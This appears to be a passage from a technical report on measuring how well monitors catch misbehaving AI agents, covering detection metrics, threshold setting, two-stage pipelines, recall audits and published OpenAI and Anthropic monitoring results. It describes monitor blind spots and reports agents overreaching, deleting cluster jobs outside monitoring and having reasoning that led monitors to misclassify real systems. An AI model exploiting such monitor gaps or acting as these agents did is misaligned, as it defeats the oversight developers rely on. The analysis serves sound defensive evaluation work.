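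Range-based precision takes the share of each flagged stretch that lies inside real events, multiplies it by the same kind of factor, and averages the results over all flagged stretches. It includes no reward for merely touching an event. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) points out that this precision is 1 whether a monitor flags one or two steps of a three-step event, and whether it flags the beginning or the end. Recall can reflect those differences, so this is mainly a reason to report both measures.

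Averaging over stretches causes a more serious problem. If a monitor makes nine correct one-step flags and one false flag that covers 1,000 steps, its range-based precision is 90%, although fewer than 1% of the steps it flagged contained misbehaviour. When flagged stretches vary greatly in length, testers should also report how much text the false ones cover.

For one-step misbehaviour scored by step, range-based recall equals ordinary recall for every α, because any hit covers the whole event in one piece and *E*, γ and *O* are therefore all 1. The choice of α starts to matter when the misbehaviour lasts for many steps.

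### Do the replacements resist random flags?

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested how well random detectors score on the metrics that have replaced point adjustment. The main test used 250 data series with one anomaly each. In the median series, the anomaly took up 0.34% of the points, close to one step in 400, but it was about 100 points long. Lyu counted a metric as failing on a series if a random detector reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

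With a single random attempt, no metric was fooled on more than 11% of the series. The results changed when Lyu kept the best of several attempts:

| Metric | Median score of one random attempt | Fooled, one attempt | Fooled, best of 10 | Fooled, best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC area over points | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, requiring 20% | 0.05 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
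| Range-based F1 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for flags that are close to an event in time, so even a random detector gets a high score. A similarity score like the one for tiny objects could have the same problem if *C* is large, because distant flags would also earn credit. The ROC area fails because all the positive points lie in one short stretch and behave almost like a single case, so the area varies a lot by chance from one attempt to the next.

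Developers rarely try random monitors, but they often try dozens of prompts and report the best one. Lyu recommends reporting either a single run or the number of attempts, and prefers metrics based on precision and recall. These metrics remained reliable on nearly every dataset, with one exception when the number of attempts was large.

### Free-response curves

Radiologists had to deal with a similar problem, because a scan may contain no lesions or several, and a reader can mark any number of places. The free-response ROC curve (FROC) allows for this. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* defines its two axes:

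- vertical: correctly marked lesions divided by all lesions;
- horizontal: false marks divided by the number of cases.

As the threshold falls, both numbers rise. The vertical axis ends at 1. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abdominal CT scans, notes that the horizontal axis has no upper limit, because a reader can make any number of false marks on one scan.

For transcripts, the curve plots the share of misbehaving passages found against the number of false flags per transcript. Plotting it requires a matching rule to decide which flags are hits and a rule for merging adjacent flags. Like a rate of false alarms per million tokens, it doesn't require a count of true negatives.

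Suppose a monitor scores steps, its scores follow the normal model used earlier for ROC curves, and the area over steps is 0.99. With 400 independent steps per transcript, its curve passes through these points:

| False positive rate by step | False flags per transcript | Passages found | Clean transcripts with any false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 58% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 33% | 4% |

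The middle two columns are the free-response curve. In the running example, even the last row means 40,000 false flags for 33 thefts found.

The free-response curve also keeps false flags from counting as detections. The monitor described earlier caught half the bad steps but had a recall of 66% by transcript. On this curve, its recall is 50%, and its false flags appear on the other axis.

The curve is hard to summarise as an area because its horizontal axis has no upper limit. The alternative version, AFROC, therefore uses only the highest-scoring false mark in each case. Its horizontal axis is the share of cases with at least one false mark above the threshold, which is shown in the last column of the table. *Extracolonic Findings* cites a recommendation to take these false marks from normal cases only. One of its two analyses had too few normal cases to do this, but developers have plenty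 of clean transcripts.

The two versions measure different things. The two monitors described earlier both raise 0.4 false flags per transcript, but one flags 33% of clean transcripts and the other flags 5%. Their free-response curves could still be identical. The alternative version would distinguish them, but it would not show how many false flags a reviewer has to work through in each flagged transcript.

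Both versions let a case with many lesions count for more than a case with one. The lung nodule study avoids this by weighting lesions so that each patient's weights add up to 1. The same weighting would stop one agent that repeats an offence 50 times from dominating a monitor's score.

### Localisation in HINTBench

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few tests that score both detection and localisation on the same agent transcripts. It has 596 transcripts, averaging 24 steps. The users and tools are harmless, and the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes, such as sending private notes to the wrong person. 536 of the transcripts are synthetic (400 risky and 136 safe), and the other 60 reconstruct patterns from real office agents. The risky transcripts average more than two risky steps each.

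A model first judges whether a transcript is unsafe. It then names the risky steps and assigns each to one of 12 types, such as continuing after an error. A named step is a hit if it is within three positions of a labelled one, and each can be matched only once. The main results, on the synthetic transcripts, are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Detection (average of safe and unsafe F1) | Localisation within 3 steps | Localisation with the exact type |
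|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 90 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 58 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 58 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 52 | 34 |

The localisation scores changed only slightly with other reasoning budgets and a simpler list of five types, and none exceeded 61. The human figures are averages over three evaluators, who trained alongside the annotators but had not seen the labels.

Detection scores highest in the table partly because of the mix of transcripts. Since 75% of the synthetic ones are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 85 for the unsafe class, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's 84. Wang, Hou and colleagues avoid this problem in their headline score by averaging the F1 for both classes, so always answering "unsafe" scores only 43. They also tested balanced samples, where Sonnet scored 82. But Sonnet flagged 24% of the safe transcripts when prompted to lean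 towards "unsafe" if in doubt. At that rate, it would flag about 240,000 clean transcripts in the running example.

The localisation scores should also be compared with guessing. The tolerance applies to numbered messages, which include both agent turns and tool results. If the average length of 24 also counts messages, a rule that named messages 4, 11 and 18 in every transcript, without reading any, would get a localisation F1 of about 50. This assumes all transcripts are equally long and risky steps occur at random positions. If the 24 steps are agent turns, each followed by a tool result, there are about twice as many messages, and the best such rule would score about 33. In both cases, the models' lead over blind guessing is smaller than a score of 58 suggests, while people's lead is large.

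Requiring the exact type makes lucky hits much rarer, but one step can break several rules at once, and the annotators followed a fixed order to choose its main type. The prompts used for the published scores didn't include the full order, so a model could find the right step, describe a real problem with it and still get no credit. When the type had to match, people lost 17 points and the models lost about 20.

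An even stricter score requires a model to get the verdict, every risky step and every type exactly right. On the five-type version, Sonnet did this for 13% of the transcripts. A model that called every transcript safe and named no steps would have scored 25%, because it would be completely right about the 136 safe ones. The three smallest models tested called most transcripts safe and scored highest on this measure. A useless monitor can therefore score as well under a very strict rule as under a lenient one.

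The labels come from how Wang, Hou and colleagues built the transcripts. They had a model insert one to three risky steps into a safe run, and three annotators then voted on whether to keep the result. Agreement on 1,147 candidates was moderate (0.54, where 1 is perfect). That score covers the votes on keeping transcripts, so it doesn't show how closely the annotators would have agreed on which step was risky if they had searched for it themselves.

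The final set includes only transcripts that all three voted to keep. This removed 331 disputed candidates, or 29%, along with 131 that all three rejected. The remaining labels are cleaner, so fewer correct answers are counted as errors, but the cases are probably also easier than average. If a monitor judged 85% of the 685 accepted transcripts correctly and 60% of the disputed ones, its accuracy on both groups together would be 77%. The filter probably raises the human scores too, because it selects cases on which people agree.

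Reviewers may have disagreed about some candidates because they read unnaturally, and a test set is better without those. But real transcripts will include conduct that careful reviewers disagree about, and a developer can't remove those transcripts from the traffic. Test designers could keep such cases in a separate group and report scores for both groups.

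## Choosing a threshold when positives are rare

Recall, precision and localisation scores all depend on the threshold. A developer can choose it by setting a false positive rate, requiring a minimum recall, minimising the expected loss from errors, or flagging only as many transcripts as people can review. The table applies these rules to the monitor with normally distributed scores and an ROC area of 0.99, in the running example of a million transcripts, 100 of them bad.

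| Rule | Clean transcripts flagged | Bad transcripts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 1,000 | 58 | 5.5% |
| Recall of 95% | 50,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| Least expected cost, if a miss costs 2,000 times as much as a false alarm | 16,400 | 88 | 0.5% |
| Budget of 200 reviews | 162 | 38 | 19% |

### Fixing an error rate

To fix the false positive rate, a developer runs the monitor on clean transcripts and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. This needs no bad transcripts, which is a great advantage when there are hardly any. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a version with a statistical guarantee. With *n* clean transcripts, it takes the most sensitive threshold for which

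(clean transcripts flagged + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target rate.

The false positive rate on new transcripts from the same source then stays within the target, on average over possible calibration sets. For a target of 0.01%, *n* has to be at least 9,999, even if the monitor flags none of the calibration transcripts. Keeping the rate within the target with 95% confidence, instead of on average, requires about 30,000.

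The guarantee doesn't cover recall. In the paper's tests, false alarms stayed within the target on two collections of harmful text, but recall was close to 100% on one and below 80% on the other.

Calibrating a threshold on the wrong unit of data can break its guaranteed limit on false rejections. *ConfGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that do predictive maintenance, designed to falsely reject at most 5% of clean data. When the threshold was calibrated on single windows of data, false rejections averaged 9.8% on engines recorded until they failed. Calibrating on whole trajectories brought the false rejection rate below 5% for every monitor tested.

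Fixing the false-alarm rate can also stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns of failures in agents' runs by sorting their progress into a limited number of risk states. With a threshold chosen for 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 experiments produced no alerts. Successful runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that alerting on it would have exceeded the 10% limit. A prompted monitor that scores from 0 to 100 can have the same problem. If 0.3% of clean transcripts get the highest score it ever gives, no threshold will flag just 0.1% of them.

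Choosing a threshold by minimum recall requires bad transcripts, and the few lowest-scoring ones determine where it falls. False alarms also increase quickly as the minimum rises. In the normal model, there are 22,000 false alarms at 90% recall, 50,000 at 95% and 168,000 at 99%.

Maximising g-mean² or balanced accuracy leads to the same threshold as the 95% rule in this model, because both metrics treat recall and the true negative rate symmetrically. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can make a system look useful when it would raise a prohibitive number of false alarms in practice.

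### Least expected cost

Let *p* be the probability that a transcript contains misbehaviour, given its score. A false alarm costs *c*_FP and a miss costs *c*_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the transcript then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN).

Suppose a false alarm wastes half an hour of a reviewer's time, worth $50, and a missed password theft costs $100,000. The developer should then flag every transcript with more than a 0.05% chance of being bad, even though nearly all the flags will be wrong. In the running example, false alarms and misses at this threshold cost about $2.1 million in total. If the developer can review only 200 transcripts, the total is $6.2 million, almost all from misses.

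The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, about one in 2,000 of the transcripts it gives a probability of 0.05% really is bad. A good ROC area doesn't ensure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares detectors of false statements in language models' answers, reports that the best-calibrated detector ranked answers barely better than chance, with an ROC area of 0.527. Even that detector's probabilities were off by 8 percentage points on average. Another detector gave 74% of all cases a score above 0.9, whether or not the answer was false. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes ranked conversations well but were also imperfectly calibrated.

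Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a monitor is calibrated on a test set in which half the transcripts contain misbehaviour, a reading of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in that set, but only 9 to 9,999 (0.09%) in the running example, where misbehaviour is much rarer. To apply the 0.05% rule, the developer would have to flag readings above 83%. Flagging every reading above 0.05% would catch almost all the misbehaviour, but it would also flag 75% of clean transcripts.

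### A review budget

With a review budget, the developer sorts transcripts by score, and people read from the top until their time runs out. Only the order matters, so the scores don't have to be probabilities. *Back to Basics* (2026) states such a budget in its monitor prompt, telling the model that auditors will look at only the top 1% of scores. In the running example, that would be 10,000 transcripts.

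Actual budgets can be far smaller. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 of them, or 200 a month, triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to people for review, and many of those came from deliberate tests.

The normal model shows how the catch grows with the budget:

| Reviews | Bad transcripts caught | Precision | Extra reviews per extra catch |
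|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 46% | 2 |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 7 |
| 200 | 38 | 19% | 13 |
| 500 | 49 | 10% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.8% | 350 |

The 200th transcript has about a 6% chance of being bad, well below the 19% average for all 200. By the cost rule, stopping there makes sense only if a miss is at most about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who thinks the ratio is closer to 2,000 should hire more reviewers.

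A drawback of a review budget is that the number of flags stays the same however much misbehaviour there is. Reviewers open 200 transcripts in a month with no misbehaviour, and the same number in a month when a new model misbehaves in thousands. The developer should therefore also track how many transcripts score above a fixed level.

### The left edge of the ROC curve

Before choosing a false positive rate, a developer can compare monitors over the range of rates that might be acceptable. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) defines the partial area as the area under the ROC curve between two chosen false positive rates. When misbehaviour is rare, the range should start at zero. Dividing the partial area by the width of the range gives the average recall within it.

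The monitor with normal scores has an average recall of 0.47 over false positive rates up to 0.1%. Of the two extreme monitors from the ROC discussion, the one that ranks 1% of clean transcripts above every bad one scores 0, and the one that ranks 98% of bad transcripts above every clean one scores 0.98. All three have a full area of 0.99, so the partial area distinguishes monitors that the full area can't. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) also argues for focusing on low false positive rates, and notes that security researchers often use a logarithmic horizontal axis to make this region visible.

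A partial area still averages over thresholds that nobody will use. The monitor with normal scores has an average recall of 31% over false positive rates up to 0.02%, or 200 false alarms, but it would catch 38% with 200 reviews. Once the review budget is known, recall at that budget is a better measure. Similarly, *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) optimises recall at a single false positive rate, which yields a usable decision rule as well as a score.

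Both measures need many clean transcripts. In a test set with 1,000 of them, one false alarm gives a rate of 0.1%, so the set provides almost no information about rates of 0.01% or lower.

### How the Gemini probes got their thresholds

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity 2. The data for setting thresholds included only ordinary prompts and attacks, so each threshold minimised

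10 × false positive rate + miss rate.

This looks as if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a missed attack. But the weights apply to rates, and there are far more ordinary prompts than attacks. At a prevalence of π, the expected cost per prompt is

(1 − π) × *c*_FP × false positive rate + π × *c*_FN × miss rate.

The same threshold minimises both formulas if *c*_FN/*c*_FP = (1 − π)/(10π). The same weights therefore imply that a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 100 is an attack, about 1,000 times as bad if one in 10,000 is, and about 100,000 times as bad if one in a million is. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights by saying that attacks are rare (they write "true negatives", presumably by mistake) and that they want to flag almost no ordinary prompts.

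They first tried a fifth of that weight on misses, which makes a miss only 200 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of one in 10,000. They raised the weight because the probes missed too many attacks. With the original weight, for example, the rolling-window probe missed 16.7% of short attacks, about twice as many as with the final weights.

The same weights also determined the overall ranking. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash answers only yes or no, so it made the same errors under both weightings. But it ranked first with the final weights and eighth with the earlier ones, below a probe that missed 92% of long attacks. A developer who publishes a weighted error should therefore state the prevalence and relative harm used to set the weights.

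### When the threshold drifts

A threshold is fixed, but scores go up or down as transcripts get longer, depending on the aggregation rule. This is why thresholds set on short prompts worked so badly for some of the Gemini probes on long ones.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each range of transcript lengths. If token scores are independent and normally distributed, and a transcript's score is the maximum of its token scores, the threshold that flags 1% of clean transcripts rises from 4.3 standard deviations above the mean at 1,000 tokens to 4.8 at 10,000 and 5.5 at 500,000. Separate thresholds restore the false positive rate but not the lost recall. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses one threshold throughout, but suggests a threshold for each step as future work because scores may depend on how far into the text they are computed.

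Separate thresholds can also help when scores differ between kinds of work. Suppose that 1% of the million transcripts come from security testing, that misbehaviour is as common there as elsewhere, and that all scores there are two standard deviations higher. With one threshold for all traffic, about 160 of the 200 reviews go to clean security tests, and the number of misbehaving transcripts caught drops from 38 to 20. If each kind of work has its own threshold, set to give the same false positive rate, the number caught returns to 38.

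If misbehaviour is more common in security testing, the monitor should have a higher false positive rate there than on other work, because the cost rule sets the same threshold on the probability of misbehaviour for every kind of work.

Each extra group needs its own clean transcripts. For a false positive rate of 0.01%, ten length ranges would need about 100,000 in total, and the longest transcripts are the hardest to collect. All the clean transcripts also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will see, as *ConfGuard* emphasises.

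Some monitors may not drift much. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block an agent's commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for approval. The classifier blocked 89% of these commands, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. The testers caught 13.6% overall, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The test doesn't show whether the classifier's false positive rate also stayed flat.

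### Two-stage monitoring

A monitor that uses little compute can read every transcript and pass a small share to one that uses more. In the simplest design, the second monitor rereads only what the first has flagged, so the pair's recall is *r*₁ × *r*₂, where *r*₁ is the first monitor's recall and *r*₂ is the second's recall on the bad cases it receives. False positive rates multiply in the same way, so the first monitor can use a much more sensitive threshold than a single monitor could. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, too few to use it alone, but they consider rates of 20% to 40% acceptable in a first filter. In the running example, however, a 20% rate would send 200,000 transcripts, or 100 billion tokens, to the second monitor.

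Auto mode works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick first stage that answers yes or no, with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and a second stage that reasons about whatever the first one blocks. The results are for single actions, not whole transcripts:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
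|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms, but it also missed about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. There were only 52 real overreaching actions, so the 17% miss rate is about nine misses. Both stages read the same input apart from the final instruction, so their errors are probably related. A tester therefore has to measure *r*₂ on cases that the first stage flagged, because recall on a fresh sample could be quite different.

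Suppose two monitors in the running example behaved similarly. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first monitor catches 83 bad transcripts and flags 9,999 clean ones. If the second monitor then keeps 89% of those bad transcripts and 4.7% of the clean ones, reviewers receive 74 bad transcripts and 470 clean ones. With the same number of reviews, the first monitor alone would catch only about 50 bad transcripts.

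But reviewers can discard cases too. If they recognise 80% of the bad transcripts, the number found drops from 74 to 59.

In another design, the cheap monitor classifies the clear cases as good or bad and defers only the uncertain ones. A bad transcript with a very high score needs a flag only from the cheap monitor, but one with a score below the uncertain range is missed because it never reaches the costly monitor. Kramár and colleagues report that deferring about 8% of their probe's cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though an appendix puts the share at about 3%. Beyond a certain point, deferring more cases increased the error again. The combination can beat Flash alone because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

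The evidence for this gain is weak. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues found the best points by varying the thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. The case for using the combination to save money is stronger, since it could match or beat Flash at a small fraction of Flash's cost.

The position of the uncertain range matters as much as its width, and the range should surround the threshold that the developer would use for a single monitor, wherever that lies on the score scale. McKenzie and colleagues deferred the cases closest to the median probe score, which worked well on test sets that were half high-stakes. In the running example, the middle 10% of transcripts would contain, on average, less than one of the 100 bad ones, so almost every transcript sent to the costly monitor would be clean. *Beyond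 Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe that adds more complex calculations only while its estimated probability of harm stays between two limits equally far from 50%. With limits of 10% and 90%, it would pass a transcript with a 1% chance of misbehaviour without further checks, although the cost rule in the running example calls for flagging anything above 0.05%.

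## Estimating recall when real cases are few

Choosing a threshold or a second monitor requires an estimate of recall, which is hard to get in deployment. Reviewers read only the transcripts the monitor flags, so they can count the cases it caught but not the ones it missed.

In the running example, the monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 10,094 transcripts and passes 989,906. Reviewers who read every flagged transcript find 95 cases of misbehaviour. They would find the same 95 whether the passed transcripts contained 5 more cases or 5,000, so they can't tell whether recall is 95% or 2%.

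### Auditing what the monitor passed

A developer can have auditors read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor passed. If a share *m* of all passed transcripts is bad, a sample of *n* contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Auditors who read *n* transcripts and find nothing can therefore be 95% confident that *m* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

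After 10,000 clean readings, the bound is 0.03%, or 300 missed cases per million transcripts, but the running example has only 100 bad transcripts in total. If the monitor had flagged none of them, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one, and often none. A clean audit therefore barely distinguishes a monitor that missed all 100 cases, which would pass 37% of the time, from one that missed five, which would pass 95% of the time.

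The 95 confirmed catches help a little, because with at most 297 misses among the passed transcripts, recall is at least 24%. To show that recall is at least 50%, auditors would have to read about 30,000 passed transcripts without finding a case, and to show 90%, about 236,000. A sample that large has a 74% chance of containing at least one of the five cases the monitor actually missed, so the attempt to show 90% would probably fail.

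One person skimming each transcript for ten minutes would need about a working year to get through 10,000, and more than 20 years for 236,000. An audit on this scale needs an AI reader, but one that resembles the monitor will tend to miss the same things. Human auditors also make mistakes, and if they recognise only half of the bad transcripts they read, the bound doubles to 600 per million. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer.

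The audits that developers describe are far smaller. In an April 2026 update on alignment risk, Anthropic reported that researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores, and they saw few important misses. This is a good check for gross failures. But if they had spent 50 of those hours on random transcripts at ten minutes each, they would have read only 300, and finding no misses in that sample wouldn't have ruled out misses in 1% of all the transcripts.

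Lawyers use the same audit and call it an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, software sorts a company's documents into a relevant pile and an irrelevant pile, and lawyers read a random sample of the irrelevant pile. The elusion rate is the share of documents in that pile that are actually relevant. Multiplying it by the size of the pile gives the number of relevant documents missed.

The test works well there because relevant documents are common. Suppose that 100,000 of a million documents are relevant, and that the software finds 80,000 of them and discards 900,000 documents, including the other 20,000. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents would contain about 33 relevant ones, which would put recall between 74% and 85%. Reading the sample would take a few days.

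When misbehaviour is rare, the elusion rate is almost meaningless unless the developer converts it to recall. In the running example, a monitor that never flags anything has a very low elusion rate, 0.01%, even though its recall is zero.

### Sampling near the threshold

Auditors can find more misses by reading the transcripts that scored just below the monitor's threshold than by reading a random sample. The monitor with normally distributed scores and an ROC area of 0.99 catches 58 of the 100 bad transcripts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 42 it misses, 26 are among the 10,000 highest-scoring transcripts below the threshold. A random sample of 10,000 passed transcripts would contain 0.4 misses on average.

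To estimate the total number of misses from such a sample, auditors weight each case they find by one divided by its chance of being selected. Suppose they read 5,000 of the 10,000 transcripts just below the threshold (the upper group) and 5,000 of the other 989,000 (the lower group). Each case found in the upper group counts as 2 misses, and each case found in the lower group counts as 198. They would expect to find 13 cases in the upper group, for an estimate of 26. About one time in 13, they would also find a case in the lower group, and the estimate would jump above 200. If they found none there, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be almost 600 misses in that group.

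This method can therefore show low recall much more easily than high recall. An estimated 26 misses near the threshold mean that recall is probably no better than 69%, but results near the threshold can't rule out more misses at lower scores.

The method also assumes that the cases a monitor misses score just below its threshold, which may not hold for the worst failures. A transcript like the one from the Claude Mythos 5 incident, whose reasoning led Anthropic's offline monitors to classify real systems as simulated, could easily score near the bottom. A prompted monitor that outputs only yes or no gives no scores near a threshold. Auditors could instead run it several times and read the transcripts on which its outputs differ.

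### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch has marks. The method is called capture-recapture, and two monitors can take the place of the two catches. If one finds *n*₁ real cases, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* cases are in both sets, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

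Suppose monitor A finds 60 of the 100 bad transcripts and monitor B finds 50, with 30 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, although the two monitors together found only 80. The method works because B's catches serve as a test set for A. A caught 30 of those 50, so its recall is about 60%.

This holds only if A's chance of catching a case is the same whether or not B caught it. That is usually false, because monitors find the same easy cases. Suppose that 50 of the acts are blatant and 50 are subtle, and that each monitor independently catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each monitor finds 50 cases, about 41 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is then 61 instead of 100, and the estimated recall is 82% instead of 50%.

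Two language models with similar training and similar prompts are a poor choice for this comparison. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and security software that reads network logs would be a better pair, because they are less likely to miss the same cases. The detectors must also cover the same transcripts. If they don't, they will find few cases in common, and the estimated total number of cases will be too high. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero.

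The estimate is imprecise when there are few cases, even if the detectors are independent. If A caught 3 of the 5 cases B found, instead of 30 of 50, its estimated recall would still be 60%, but the plausible range would widen from 46–72% to 23–88%.

### Intervals on small tests

Those ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A method for computing such intervals should produce one that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the Wilson interval is

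(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

It remains usable with few or no errors, whereas the simpler textbook formula gives a zero-width interval after a test without errors.

The language-model judge tested on StepShield flagged 6 of 108 clean runs, a false positive rate of 5.6%, with an interval from 2.6% to 11.6%. Felicia and colleagues calculate that the judge's precision would be 0.60 if 8.1% of runs were bad, as in their full test set. The precision would be 0.76 if the false positive rate were 2.6%, and 0.42 if it were 11.6%. They call 8.1% a realistic rate of bad runs, but it is about 800 times the prevalence in the running example, where the same interval would mean 26,000 to 116,000 false alarms.

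An interval of this kind accounts only for random sampling error. On StepShield's larger set, with clean runs from other templates, the same judge had a false positive rate of 36%, far outside the interval. Runs from the same template also resemble one another, so 108 runs may amount to fewer than 108 independent cases.

A developer who wants a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 needs far more clean transcripts. The table shows the interval for a monitor whose test results match that rate exactly.

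| Clean transcripts | False alarms | 95% interval, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.3 to 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

By the rule of three, 30,000 clean transcripts with no false alarms would show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Measuring the rate to within about 20% takes a million clean transcripts. Ordinary traffic supplies this many.

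Few real cases are available for measuring recall. A monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59 real cases to show with 95% confidence that its recall exceeds 95%. No developer has published a set of independent real incidents anywhere near that size.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published information about their offline monitoring. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor of internal coding agents had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, and none at the highest level. The monitor had also flagged everything that employees had reported on their own.

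If a monitor raised no top-level alerts in 30 million sessions, the rule of three would put the rate of such alerts below one in 10 million sessions, with 95% confidence. That rate is the prevalence of severe misconduct multiplied by the monitor's recall, so the limit on prevalence depends on recall. Severe misconduct would be at least that rare if the monitor caught every case, but it could occur in one session in 10,000 if the monitor caught only one case in 1,000.

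The employees' reports offer separate evidence about recall, as a capture-recapture test in which people are the second detector. The monitor caught every case they reported. How much this proves depends partly on the number of reports. With 20 out of 20, recall below 86% would be unlikely, but with 3 out of 3, it could be as low as 37%. GovAI raises the more serious objection that the result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The same dependence between detectors made 50% recall look like 82% in the example above.

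Some misbehaviour is discovered through the damage it does. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an agent that was running outside the automated monitoring and deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Cases like this are useful for testing a monitor, but they are a biased sample because they exclude misbehaviour that does no visible damage, such as quietly copying a password file.

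Anthropic has published more about how its monitors perform on known cases, including a few real ones. The second stage of its pipeline discards 95% of what one monitor flags, then selects about 30 summaries a week for a researcher. To test this stage, staff added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the stage kept four of them. Anthropic also checked whether the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped its three main cybersecurity incidents.

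| Test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 | 36–92% |
| Monitor flags transcripts that people wrote for an exercise | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Second stage passes on those transcripts | 4 of 5 | 38–96% |
| Auto mode blocks the main cybersecurity incidents | 2 of 3 | 21–94% |

All four results are compatible with a recall of 60% and with one of 90%.

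The test with five planted transcripts partly answers GovAI's complaint that Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged attacks reach a human reviewer, but it is tiny and covers only one of the two pipelines. The concern is justified by two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. According to Anthropic, the first stage flagged both incidents but the second stage surfaced neither, probably because its filters concentrate on more dangerous kinds of misconduct. Both incidents would still count as successes in a table of first-stage flag rates.

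GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attack transcripts that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Anthropic already reports how heavily it samples several kinds of internal traffic, but it withholds details of the monitoring's weaknesses to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. Outsiders need to know how much is monitored to interpret the other numbers. If a company monitored 80% of its agents' transcripts and caught 90% of the bad ones among them, its overall recall would be 72%, assuming misbehaviour was equally common in the unmonitored transcripts.

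Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring rests partly on recall for single transcripts and partly on the argument that a model that misbehaved seriously would probably do so more than once. If the monitor catches each act with probability *r*, independently, it catches at least one of *k* acts with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. At 30% recall, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten acts. This is enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a model misbehaves.

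This argument depends on repeated acts, which may be a problem. Anthropic considers a model that misbehaves at random, at the rate most likely to produce exactly one act (an average of one per model), and calculates that it would still be more likely to misbehave either never or at least twice. The probability is indeed about 63%, but more than half of that is the chance of never misbehaving. Among models that misbehaved at all, 58% would do so exactly once at this rate, compared with 16% at an average of three acts per model. Repetition also helps much less if the monitor misses every act for the same reason.

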